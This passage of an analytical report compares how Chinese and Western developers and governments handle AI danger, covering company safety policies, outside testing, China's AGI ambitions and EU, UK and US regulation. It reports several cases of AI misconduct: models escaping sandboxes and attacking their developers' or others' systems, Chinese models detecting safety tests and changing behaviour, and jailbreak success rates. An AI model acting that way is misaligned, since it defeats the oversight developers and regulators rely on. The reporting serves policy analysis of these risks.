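**DeepSeek** asked an outside party to assess whether V4 Pro could escape human control. Thorbecke gives no result for this test either, and a developer that commissions a test usually influences what the testers can see. Around the start of December, DeepSeek published a policy with stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The 31 risks in the official standard include neither biological weapons nor loss of control, so the policy is some evidence against China Media Project's reading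 of what DeepSeek means by safety. The policy is only a promise until DeepSeek delays or stops a release because of it.

Moonshot limited the hacking abilities of its newest model in October. Neither Reuters nor Thorbecke describes how. The method matters because removing a trained refusal is much easier than teaching a model knowledge it lacks.

**Zhipu** released the weights of GLM 5.3 in stages after security reviews. A staged release gives the company time to find flaws while fewer people have the model, but it offers no protection after the last stage. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, has said that self-improving AI systems will require international cooperation to guarantee safety "for all the world".

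**Alibaba** kept its more powerful model closed, which preserves the safeguards that an open release would give up. Keeping it closed also lets Alibaba charge for access to a model nobody else can run, so the decision is weak evidence about the company's motives.

MiniMax gave the most specific account of a danger it had found. The company said its M4 model had broken modern encryption schemes that had no publicly known weaknesses. It also said M4 had combined several security flaws to escape from a sandbox (an isolated test environment), gain greater privileges on outside machines and attack MiniMax's own systems. MiniMax strengthened its defenses and removed some abilities from the public version.

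MiniMax gave up abilities that it could have advertised and sold, which looks like restraint, but it plans to provide them to a small number of approved research institutions in China. That arrangement might suit a government that wanted powerful hacking tools only for itself. The state also owns Ma's newspaper, which has an interest in presenting Chinese companies as responsible.

None of the six is known to have abandoned a model because of a test. Liu Wei, a Beijing professor whom Ma interviewed, described the trend as "not an abandonment of open sourcing, but stricter release thresholds for frontier systems".

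### What outside testers have found

SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmarking group, published its first safety benchmark in September 2023, and the state-affiliated think tank CAICT released its first safety evaluations in April 2024, according to ChinAI.

CAICT's 2025 tests of Chinese coding models found weak defenses against misuse, and non-experts were able to obtain working attack code. The models rejected fewer than 40 percent of advanced prompts written to get around their safeguards. When testers asked them to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes, they resisted only 53.7 percent of the time, according to Concordia AI. The tests didn't compare them with foreign models, which may have done better or worse.

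Two comparisons suggest that Chinese models are not always worse on safety than Western ones. Researchers at Shanghai AI Lab assessed about 20 Chinese and Western models in 2025. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in the newsletter Import AI that the researchers' concerns and results resembled those of Western laboratories. *The Chinese AI Surge* (Kerravala, 2025) describes a red-teaming exercise in which one Chinese open model matched or beat Claude and GPT on safety. But one model's result is weak evidence about the others, and all these tests predate the models of autumn 2026.

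Results on hacking go out of date especially quickly. In late 2025, Shanghai AI Lab and two partners published PACEbench, a test in which models attack simulated networks with several machines and real defenses. The seven frontier models they tried could exploit some single flaws, but none got past defenses such as web application firewalls, and the researchers concluded that current models were not yet a significant threat. About a year later, MiniMax reported that M4 had attacked the company's own infrastructure. The tests were different, so they don't measure the rate of progress, but the 2025 conclusion is no longer reliable.

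Testing for loss of control is newer. Researchers at a Shanghai lab linked to Fudan University examined five prominent open-weight models and concluded that the "basic building blocks" of losing human control were already present and measurable. Thorbecke, who describes the study, gives no scores, and a model can have abilities that could contribute to an escape without being able to escape. The study matters mainly as evidence that researchers in China are investigating this danger in Chinese models and publishing their findings.

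Another weakness of these tests is that models can sometimes recognize them. Neo Research, a lab in Singapore, used a version of an Anthropic test that puts a model in a fictional situation where someone threatens its goals or continued operation. It found that several Chinese models detected the test and changed their behavior. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60 percent on awareness of being tested, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

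*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months, Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that one scenario was probably fictional. DeepSeek had tested this model for escape from human control, so a reassuring result would mean little unless the testers also reported how often the model suspected a test. The same problem affects tests of American models.

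Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that Chinese authorities began building their own safety benchmark in 2026. Its stated concerns include data leaks and invented facts, but a good score on those would not show that a model is hard to misuse or easy to control.

### Why they published so little

Indifference is the simplest explanation for Chinese developers' record on safety up to September 2026, but a shortage of chips and staff, the lack of a legal duty, and commercial pressure could also explain it. All four would lead to few published tests, so the 3.6 percent figure alone isn't enough to choose among them. Other evidence can rule out some of them as the whole explanation.

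A shortage of resources explains only part of Chinese developers' safety record. According to the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Chinese companies have limited access to the best chips for safety evaluation, as well as for training and running models. Thorough tests of hacking or loss of control need a lot of computing power, so some companies may have skipped them to save it. But once a company has run a test, publishing the results takes almost no further resources.

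Chinese companies also assigned staff to political testing, and the official standard requires them to update their test questions at least once a month. A company that can train a model to avoid naming Uyghur cultural programs has people who know how to shape a model's answers, and it could have assigned some of them to questions about pathogens.

Weak legal requirements seem to explain this difference better. Chinese companies tested for what the regulator checked and disclosed little about dangers it didn't check. American developers also published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, which suggests that companies in both countries respond to law. If this explanation is right, a Chinese rule requiring tests for weapons knowledge and loss of control would quickly change what companies do.

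Commercial pressure is harder to measure, but some developers describe it openly. In September 2026, Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, wrote a widely shared blog post about helping to build systems that would soon program as well as Liu. Zhang (2026) translates part of it in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Liu reasoned that if DeepSeek slowed down, other companies would build the same models anyway, so "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too." Liu also did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make advanced AI cheap and open to everyone.

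The post is one employee's view, and it is more about lost jobs and concentrated power than about weapons or loss of control. Still, Liu sees serious harm in the technology and keeps building it for the same reason many Americans give for not slowing down.

The changes of autumn 2026 are the best evidence that Chinese developers aren't purely indifferent to AI danger. Tencent had to filter its training data before it finished the model, so it must have made that decision before November 3, when officials announced plans for faster AI legislation. But a company that cared only about profit might have made some of the same changes. AI-driven cyberattacks had alarmed people around the world, TC260 had just published its third safety framework, and a developer that expects regulation may want to show that it already behaves well. The evidence doesn't yet show whether the developers acted out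 of real concern or in anticipation of regulation.

This evidence is also about companies, whereas the belief is about governments. Chinese officials may have encouraged the changes in private, but a voluntary safety report from Tencent doesn't show that Beijing acts on AI danger.

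## Whether China is racing for dominance in AI

The belief that foreign governments disregard AI danger includes the claim that they will pursue power through AI whatever the risk. The Chinese government's own plans make clear that it wants power from AI. But as of December 2026, there is little evidence that the state is racing to build AGI or superintelligence, although several Chinese companies openly want to build AGI.

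"Racing for dominance" could refer to any of four aims:

- economic growth from using AI widely;
- technological self-reliance, which means not depending on foreign chips and software;
- military advantage;
- being first to AGI or superintelligence.

An American slowdown would affect these aims differently. Factories and hospitals can use models some months behind the frontier, so China would presumably keep spreading AI through its economy whatever American laboratories did. Being first to AGI depends far more on leading at the frontier, and people who argue that America can't slow down usually have the race to AGI in mind.

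### Growth through wide use

China's 2017 AI plan, which alarmed Washington, set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Newer Chinese policies put more weight on how widely people and businesses use AI. In August 2025, the State Council launched the AI+ Initiative to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The initiative aims to have more than 70 percent of key areas of the economy and government using the newest AI devices and software agents by 2027 (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025, *The party's AI*, Australian Strategic Policy Institute). The goal for 2030 is 90 percent (VandeHei, 2026, *Inside China's mind on AI*). As noted in Transformer, the initiative's blueprint does not mention AGI or superintelligence.

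China has domestic reasons to want this. VandeHei notes that its population has shrunk for four years in a row, that youth unemployment is 19 percent, and that house prices have been falling for five years. Robots could do some of the work of an aging population, but could also make it harder for young people to find jobs. VandeHei seems wrong to say that Beijing isn't alarmed by white-collar job losses, because the government's newest five-year plan discusses AI's effect on employment in several sections.

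### Doing without foreign chips

China's legislature adopted that plan, the 15th Five-Year Plan, in March 2026. It covers 2026 to 2030 and guides budgets and officials' priorities across the country. It mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the previous plan, according to Martin Chorzempa in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments.

Some of the strongest language in China's *15th Five-Year Plan* concerns self-reliance. In Euclera's English translation, the government promises "unconventional measures" to achieve "decisive breakthroughs" in chips, machine tools, basic software and several other technologies. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) connects these measures with China's bid to lead in AI. But the listed technologies don't include AI models, which the plan covers in a separate passage with milder wording.

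The state also spends money on this aim. Contributors to the DigiChina forum describe several kinds of support:

- The finance ministry has proposed a 20 percent price advantage for domestic products when government buyers compare bids.
- Subsidies have reportedly cut electricity costs by up to half for some data centers that use Chinese AI chips.
- Banks had lent 3.63 trillion yuan (over $500 billion) to small and medium-sized technology companies by the end of 2025, though this covers every kind of technology.

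Beijing has even accepted slower progress in AI for the sake of self-reliance. After Washington relaxed its limits on selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China, Beijing restricted imports to protect its own chip industry, according to Kyle Chan in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. A government determined to reach AGI as soon as possible would probably have bought every H200 it could get. Beijing may have calculated that relying on American chips would leave it exposed if Washington cut them off again. The decision is good evidence that Beijing was not in a desperate hurry, but it doesn't show much about how much power Beijing eventually wants.

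### Whether Beijing has pooled its computing power

A state race to AGI would probably need a great deal of computing power in one place, because developers train the largest models on huge numbers of closely connected chips. Beijing is building a national computing network, but so far its purpose is not to prepare for such a race.

Kendra Schaefer, a China technology analyst, explains in the DigiChina forum that the network is meant to send work to data centers with spare capacity. Local governments had built many data centers without checking whether anyone needed them, and China's chips are too scarce to leave idle. According to China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026), officials and engineers in July 2026 described the network as a basic public utility that would make computing as easy to get as electric light. Such a network helps many users run many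 small jobs, but it is a poor substitute for one enormous cluster.

Transformer reported in 2026 that the Chinese government had made no concerted move to centralize computing power. One line in the Five-Year Plan promises feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale intelligent computing clusters", which could lead to such a move. If Beijing built such a cluster and reserved it for a single developer, that would be much stronger evidence of a race than any speech. The national network might also help officials move computing power to a favored project quickly, since they would know where the chips were and who was using them.

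### How much each country spends

American companies spend several times as much as Chinese ones on data centers and other equipment. *US vs. China*, a comparison by the investment company Capital Group, estimates capital spending by large cloud and technology companies in each country as of July 2026.

| | 2025 | 2026 (projected) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $425 billion | $791 billion |
| China | $57 billion | $118 billion |
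| American spending for each Chinese dollar | $7.50 | $6.70 |

The credit rating agency Moody's projects higher Chinese spending, at $140–165 billion a year in 2026 and 2027, compared with over $785 billion for the six largest American companies in 2026, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese cloud firms' AI spending to trail US peers* (2026). The American figure is about five or six times as large.

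But Chinese spending is growing fast. Capital Group estimates that it will roughly double in 2026, while American spending grows by 86 percent. In May, ByteDance was considering spending as much as $70 billion in 2026, according to Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026). That is more than all the Chinese companies in Capital Group's comparison spent in 2025.

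These figures show more about what China can do than about what it wants. Capital Group leaves out government spending, and a dollar may buy more in one country than in the other. According to VandeHei, for instance, electricity is the biggest obstacle to new American data centers, while China has plenty. China may also be trying to win even if it is far behind, since its companies have less money and fewer advanced chips, and some would probably spend more if they could.

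### What the Chinese military wants

China's military has been explicit about wanting AI. According to the defense publisher Janes, the Five-Year Plan prioritizes the shift toward "intelligentised" warfare, including autonomous systems.

The most detailed public evidence comes from the military's own shopping lists. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. They found the requests with keyword searches and a language model, had the model translate them, and then read a large subset themselves. The PLA asked companies for:

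- systems that help commanders choose targets and plan operations;
- tools for finding American ships and submarines;
- software to predict social unrest and political tension from news and social media;
- a way to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles;
- tools for making deepfakes as well as detecting them.

Probasco and colleagues write that the PLA wants AI to help with decisions partly because it sees weaknesses in its own officers. But a commander who distrusts his officers may rely too much on AI, and a wrong forecast of an enemy's next move could turn a crisis into a war.

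The requests show ambition more clearly than ability, since they don't show whether a company delivered the system or whether it worked. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments, and none was for a major weapons system. The researchers couldn't include classified documents, and they don't link to the requests because these are no longer online. State-owned companies still lead AI-related military procurement, but newer suppliers from outside the traditional defense industry appear to play a substantial part, according to CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*. Some research institutes without well-documented ties to the defense sector also win contracts. A civilian laboratory's work may therefore reach the PLA even if it had no military purpose.

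Military use of AI alone does not make China unusual. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the Pentagon's Maven Smart System helped American planners select more than 1,000 Iranian targets within 24 hours. Anyone who treats the PLA's requests as proof of recklessness has to judge Maven by the same standard.

### AI in policing and censorship

The Chinese state also uses AI to strengthen its control over its people. The Five-Year Plan lists "public security management" and "cyberspace governance" among the uses of AI that the government wants to expand. Ryan and colleagues examined how this works in practice, using procurement documents, company filings, job advertisements and tests of AI models.

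They found that police use AI for surveillance and for predicting crime, and that Beijing is pushing courts to use it even to recommend verdicts and sentences. The state is paying for language models in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean to monitor what speakers of those languages write and say. Companies have little commercial reason to build such models. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell censorship software to smaller companies, which need it to comply with the law. More than 100 job advertisements for censors showed that companies still need human reviewers to judge political and cultural meaning.

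The researchers also showed several models about 200 images, many of them politically sensitive, such as photographs of the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Chinese models refused to describe such images or left out sensitive details more often than American ones. Some Chinese models did so even when run on servers in the United States, which suggests that their developers trained the censorship into them.

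Ryan and colleagues conclude that "AI safety" in China means political control. The Human Rights Foundation, which campaigns against authoritarian governments, paid for their report, but the report's evidence of repression is specific and convincing. Their conclusion about safety goes too far, because it leaves out TC260's warnings about AI that resists shutdown.

### The case that China isn't racing to AGI

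The Five-Year Plan's section on algorithms calls for "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. But the wording is cautious and takes up less than half a sentence. As Johanna Costigan notes in the DigiChina forum, the government's 2026 work report doesn't mention AGI, which suggests officials see it as a distant goal.

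The Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能) can mean either "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) or "general-purpose AI", a system with many uses. *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats the phrase as a new national goal. A commenter replies that Chinese AI plans have used the term since 2017 and that "general-purpose" is the better translation. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), from Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, accepts "AGI" as a translation but warns that the Chinese term doesn't necessarily carry the same associations.

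A second, less noticed reference appears in the plan's list of frontier science projects, which includes building a "brain-inspired general intelligence system" alongside research on how the brain works. This fits the view that Beijing is trying several routes to more general AI, rather than relying only on larger language models as an American-style race to AGI would require.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argued in The Wire China in September 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was near and saw today's methods as a promising step that probably wouldn't be enough. Some leading Chinese scientists agree. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao think true AGI will need a body and experience of the physical world, according to Transformer.

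Matt Sheehan told Transformer that the Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals in the next five years. Chan similarly argues in the Brookings article that Chinese companies compete to make models cheaper to run, attract more users, and put models into cars, phones and robots. Chan adds that they do this partly because they can't afford to match American computing power, so their choices don't fully show what they would do with more chips.

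The most persuasive of this evidence is Beijing's limits on H200 imports and its failure to concentrate computing power. Officials can easily play down AGI in a public plan while pursuing it in private, but turning away advanced chips deprives Chinese developers of computing power.

### The case that it is, or soon will be

The leaders of some Chinese companies are much more ambitious than the Five-Year Plan. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, have both said they want to build AGI. By February 2026, Chinese technology leaders and researchers were discussing AGI openly, according to High Capacity's *Does China care about AGI?* (2026), although policymakers still didn't seem focused on a race.

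Their ambitions had grown by November. In an essay that month, jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea". These remarks matter more than the word "AGI" in a government plan because the most serious argument for racing depends on AI that can improve itself, which Chinese developers are now pursuing. But jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies believe in AGI without yet taking superintelligence seriously. If so, they may be working toward self-improving AI without expecting whoever builds it first to win a decisive victory.

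The Chinese government's language has also become more combative. Chorzempa finds military metaphors in the Five-Year Plan, including a call to "storm heavily fortified positions", and many calls to "accelerate" AI development. He thinks the plan has "striking similarities" to the American AI Action Plan, since both governments see AI as crucial to their rivalry and want to develop it faster. If the American plan is evidence of a race, then the Chinese plan is also some evidence of one.

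Späth goes further, arguing that for these two countries AI is "genuinely first-past-the-post", because the best models, the most computing power and the most talent will help decide which one dominates the world. If that is right, China has a strong reason to race. The argument is weaker evidence that China is already racing, because governments often miss or reject opportunities that outside analysts think are obvious.

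The hardest objection to answer is that China could have a secret AGI program. A government would not describe such a program in a five-year plan, and the military requests that disappeared from the internet show how quickly public evidence can vanish. A large program would still be hard to hide completely, because it would need huge numbers of advanced chips. China is short of these chips, and companies competing for them would probably notice. A smaller program inside a company or a military institute would be much easier to hide.

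Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a race. If a race requires a central government project like the one that built the atomic bomb, nobody has shown that China has such a project. But the American effort is also mostly the work of private companies, encouraged by their government. By that looser standard, some Chinese companies are already racing, though they have far less money and their government is more interested in applying AI.

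The most recent assessment supports a cautious version of the argument that China is not racing. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues concluded that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". The "yet" is important because Chinese companies' budgets and ambitions have both grown since Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote in 2025, and Beijing could change course within months if it decided that self-improving AI was close.

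### Why wanting power doesn't rule out fear

China could want power and still care about the danger of AI, though people who hold the belief often infer from the first that it doesn't care. Governments built nuclear weapons to gain power and also put locks on them, because a weapon that anyone could set off would threaten its owner too.

The Communist Party is in a similar position with AI. It insists on leading "the entire AI+ action", a phrase from the policy that Ryan and colleagues quote. It wants AI in police stations, courts, ministries and the army. The more it relies on AI for this work, the more it stands to lose if the systems deceive their operators or stop following instructions. For example, a police force that depends on an AI system to warn of protests could be caught unprepared if the system withheld information.

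China's Five-Year Plan calls for both more AI in government and security and more research on interpretability (understanding why a model does what it does), emergency responses to AI accidents, and risk management throughout a system's life. But according to AI Safety in China, the only specific risks the plan mentions are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches, so it's weak evidence that the government fears anything worse.

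Chinese leaders often talk about threats to the Party. In September 2026, China's spy chief, Chen Yixin, publicly warned that enemies could use AI for "cognitive warfare against China" and endanger its "political security, institutional security and ideological security". VandeHei infers from this that the leadership worries more about AI turning against the regime than about rogue AI that could end humanity. He may be right, but the two fears overlap.

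The Party's interest in power gives it good reason to guard against some dangers and almost none to guard against others.

| Danger | Does the Party's interest in power favor caution? |
|---|---|
| AI escapes human control | Yes, because the Party would lose control too |
| Criminals or terrorists misuse a model | Yes for attacks in China, less so for attacks abroad |
| The army acts on a faulty AI forecast | Partly, since a mistaken war could threaten the Party but so could losing one |
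| Police and courts use AI to repress citizens | No, because the Party wants this use |

The table covers motives, and a government with a good motive can still act badly. A Party used to controlling companies, newspapers and courts may overestimate how well it can control AI. Given its interests, the Party might accept limits on AI that improves itself, particularly if American companies faced the same limits, but it would almost certainly reject any that reduced police surveillance.

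## How other governments, including the American one, treat AI danger

As a group, governments outside the United States are at least as attentive to AI danger as the American federal government. The European Union and South Korea have binding rules for developers of the most capable models, and Britain has an experienced testing institute. The American federal government has a testing center but no general AI law, though three states have passed laws for frontier developers. Most foreign governments, however, have few frontier developers in their countries, so they give up much less by being cautious than the United States would.

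| Government | Main rule for frontier developers | Testing body | Stance on catastrophic risk | Latest notable change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act, enforceable against model developers since August 2026 | AI Office | Developers must assess and reduce it | Reported preparations to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic (December 2026) |
| United Kingdom | No frontier AI law | AI Security Institute | Ministers warn of it but rely mainly on testing | Business secretary rejected a new law (December 2026) |
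| South Korea | AI Basic Act | AI Safety Institute | Developers of very large models must manage risks | Act took effect (January 2026) |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act, without penalties | AI Safety Institute | Voluntary guidance | First national AI plan under the Act (December 2025) |
| India | Guidelines only | IndiaAI Safety Institute | Guidelines list loss of control as a risk | Labeling rules for AI-made content (February 2026) |
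| UAE and Saudi Arabia | No known frontier AI law | None known | Little official detail | American approval of large chip sales (November 2025) |
| Russia | No known frontier AI law | None known | Little official detail | Resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons (November 2026) |
| United States | No federal law; laws in California, New York and Illinois | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | States regulate it; the president's statements vary | Trump rejected "robust regulation" (November 2026) |

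### What binds developers in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Their developers must document how the models work, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test those models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. By default, this category includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

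A 2025 code of practice explains how to meet these duties and lists four risks that developers should examine in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The European Commission, the EU's executive, says that most of the relevant companies have signed the code, but Meta refused.

For the first year, the European Commission's AI Office could only discuss compliance with developers. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, get access to a model for testing, require a developer to reduce a risk, and fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. It can also have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market. The Commission still describes technical talks as its "first tool of choice".

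Within weeks, the office used these powers to send its first formal requests for information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, dates them to August 24. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives the date as September 1 and counts more than 30 recipients.

In October the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of the summer's escapes, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organizations during tests. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are getting harder to monitor.

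People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations that could open in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Publicly, the Commission has said only that it is assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The companies have a possible defense, because the Act exempts research and the models escaped during testing. The Commission could argue that the companies had failed to assess the risks of their internal work, but *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers that work. If it doesn't, the EU's law, like China's rules for public AI services, leaves out internal work done before a model's release.

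The EU also has trouble finding out what happens in American laboratories. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face break-in from "a corporate blog post", according to Gao's *EU AI Regulation Enters the "Substantive Enforcement" Phase* (2026). The unit that evaluates frontier models had 36 staff when its powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people for this work by 2030. In a letter to EU leaders, reported in Uuk's Future of Life Institute newsletter, Pour Demain and other groups wrote that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU should be able to check claims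 about computing power and test results.

### What Europe delayed

An amendment to the EU's AI Act that took effect in July 2026 delayed the rules for "high-risk" systems, which are used in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit and medical devices. The rules will apply from December 2, 2027, for most of these systems and from August 2, 2028, for those built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Starting on December 2, 2026, the amendment also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent.

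Lawfare points out that the delay doesn't directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models. The duties on weapons knowledge and loss of control stayed in place, though some people may read the delay as a European retreat on extreme risk.

The delay shows that the EU is willing to postpone rules that are expensive for its own economy. It postponed the high-risk rules, which apply to thousands of European banks, manufacturers and employers. The rules for systemic risk fall mostly on American companies, with France's Mistral as the main exception. Officials also needed time to finish the technical standards, and national governments weren't ready. Gao reports that by March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be the contact point for enforcement.

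### Britain tests models but has not passed a law

Britain has put more effort into expertise than into law. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, has more than a hundred technical experts, according to a speech by Britain's minister for AI (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). These experts test models for dangerous abilities, often before release. In autumn 2026, they found that two OpenAI models could break into the hardest simulated network the institute had built.

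The institute depends on developers' cooperation. No British law obliges a company to hand over a model or to delay a release if the tests go badly. The Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to place "binding regulation" on the few companies developing the most powerful models, but its government has not introduced such a law.

British ministers have moved closer to legislation without committing to it. In October 2026 the government proposed to consider stronger protections through its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, mainly for essential services such as hospitals and utilities. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) names loss of control among the risks and describes work on reporting serious incidents and near misses. The protections would help Britain withstand an AI system that escaped, but would do little to stop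 a developer from building one.

Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and told developers not to release a system whose risks they cannot control. He compared the present to the Industrial Revolution, when laws protecting children in factories achieved little until Britain appointed inspectors in 1833, at first only four for thousands of mills. The comparison supports building the institute, but it also supports passing a law, since the factory inspectors had one to enforce.

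On December 6 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected both a law to slow or regulate frontier AI and a legal duty to have models independently tested before release. *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he feared Britain would lose access to the best models. Officials also worry that a new regulator could cost the institute its early access to American models. Shortly before Reynolds's statement, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had called for testing before release to become the norm. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) had described a government unable to agree on how far rules should go or which risks they should cover.

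Reynolds did not dismiss the danger. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying that it is "not as easy" as passing a law after which "these risks will go away". This is a version of the American argument about China, but here Britain fears acting alone. It has some force, because a company could withhold a model from Britain more easily than from a market the size of the EU or the United States. But it does not justify doing nothing, especially since Google DeepMind, a leading developer, has its headquarters in London.

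### South Korea, Japan and India

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Developers of systems trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold, must identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life and have a way to respond to accidents. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, which is trivial for a company such as OpenAI, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The Act is therefore better evidence of what Korean lawmakers worry about than of their willingness to confront a developer. They also had reason to keep the law lenient, since Korea wants companies like Naver and LG to catch up with the leading AI companies.

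Japan chose an even softer approach. Its AI Promotion Act of 2025 asks companies to cooperate with the government and lets officials investigate harmful uses and give guidance, but it sets no fines. Japan also led the G7's Hiroshima process, which produced a voluntary code for developers of advanced AI in 2023. Both countries have public institutes that study AI safety, and in 2024 both joined a network of such institutes with the United States, Britain and others.

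India has no general AI law. Its government issued guidelines in November 2025 that list loss of control among the risks of AI but conclude that existing laws can handle most problems. It acted faster on deepfakes, and in February 2026 it required platforms to label AI-made content. India's leaders usually present AI as a means of development, and many of the harms they discuss, such as fraud and exclusion from public services, already affect people.

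None of the three has a developer whose models regularly match the best American ones. Unless their companies catch up, a weak rule in Japan or India matters less for the danger from frontier AI than the same rule would in the United States.

### The Gulf states and Russia

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia come closer to the stereotype of governments that pursue AI power. *The Role of the Middle East in the US-China Race to AI* (Carchidi and Soliman, 2024) describes them as building their own AI industries and competing for regional leadership. Neither has a known law aimed at catastrophic risk from frontier models. But Abu Dhabi's G42 and its Technology Innovation Institute signed voluntary safety commitments in Seoul in 2024, alongside companies such as OpenAI and Google, and G42 published a safety framework the next year. Both developers have close ties to the state, so their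 promises carry some weight, but outsiders have little way to check whether they are kept.

Russia has done less to address AI danger. In 2017 President Vladimir Putin told students that AI brings threats that are difficult to predict, then said that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". People who fear an arms race still quote the second remark. Russia has since adopted an AI strategy and a voluntary ethics code, but neither gives a regulator power over dangerous models. Russia has no known developer near the frontier. Its most consequential AI decisions concern weapons, where it has resisted limits.

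### What the American federal government has done

Biden's 2023 executive order required companies training very large models to tell the federal government about the training and share the results of safety tests. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Congress has not replaced it with a law, and no federal law requires a company to test a frontier model before releasing it.

Trump kept the government's AI testing body but changed its purpose. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. The 2025 AI Action Plan then called for the center to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also called for research on understanding and controlling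 AI systems, and for stricter screening of customers who order synthetic DNA. These measures suggest that the administration had some concern about AI danger.

In 2025 the center worked with the British institute to test OpenAI and Anthropic systems, and the companies fixed weaknesses that the testers found. The center also evaluated DeepSeek's models and reported that they were much easier to hijack than American ones. Like its British counterpart, the center relies on voluntary agreements with American developers, and it has a political interest in showing that Chinese models are worse.

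The administration has also tried to stop states from regulating AI where the federal government has not. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Some members of Congress want stricter regulation. In September 2026 Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill to create a permanent AI Safety Board with fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of concerns about AI and data centers, so such a bill may be more likely to pass in 2027, though Trump could veto it.

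### What the states have done

State laws now do much of what a federal law would. California's SB 53 matters most because several leading developers are based there. Since January 2026, it has required large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers models that help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evade their developer's control.

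California's SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must explain how they manage the danger that such a model will get around oversight. SB 53 is clearer about internal models than the EU's law, since lawyers are still arguing about its research exemption. But SB 53 doesn't let a regulator block a release when the developer's safety plan is weak.

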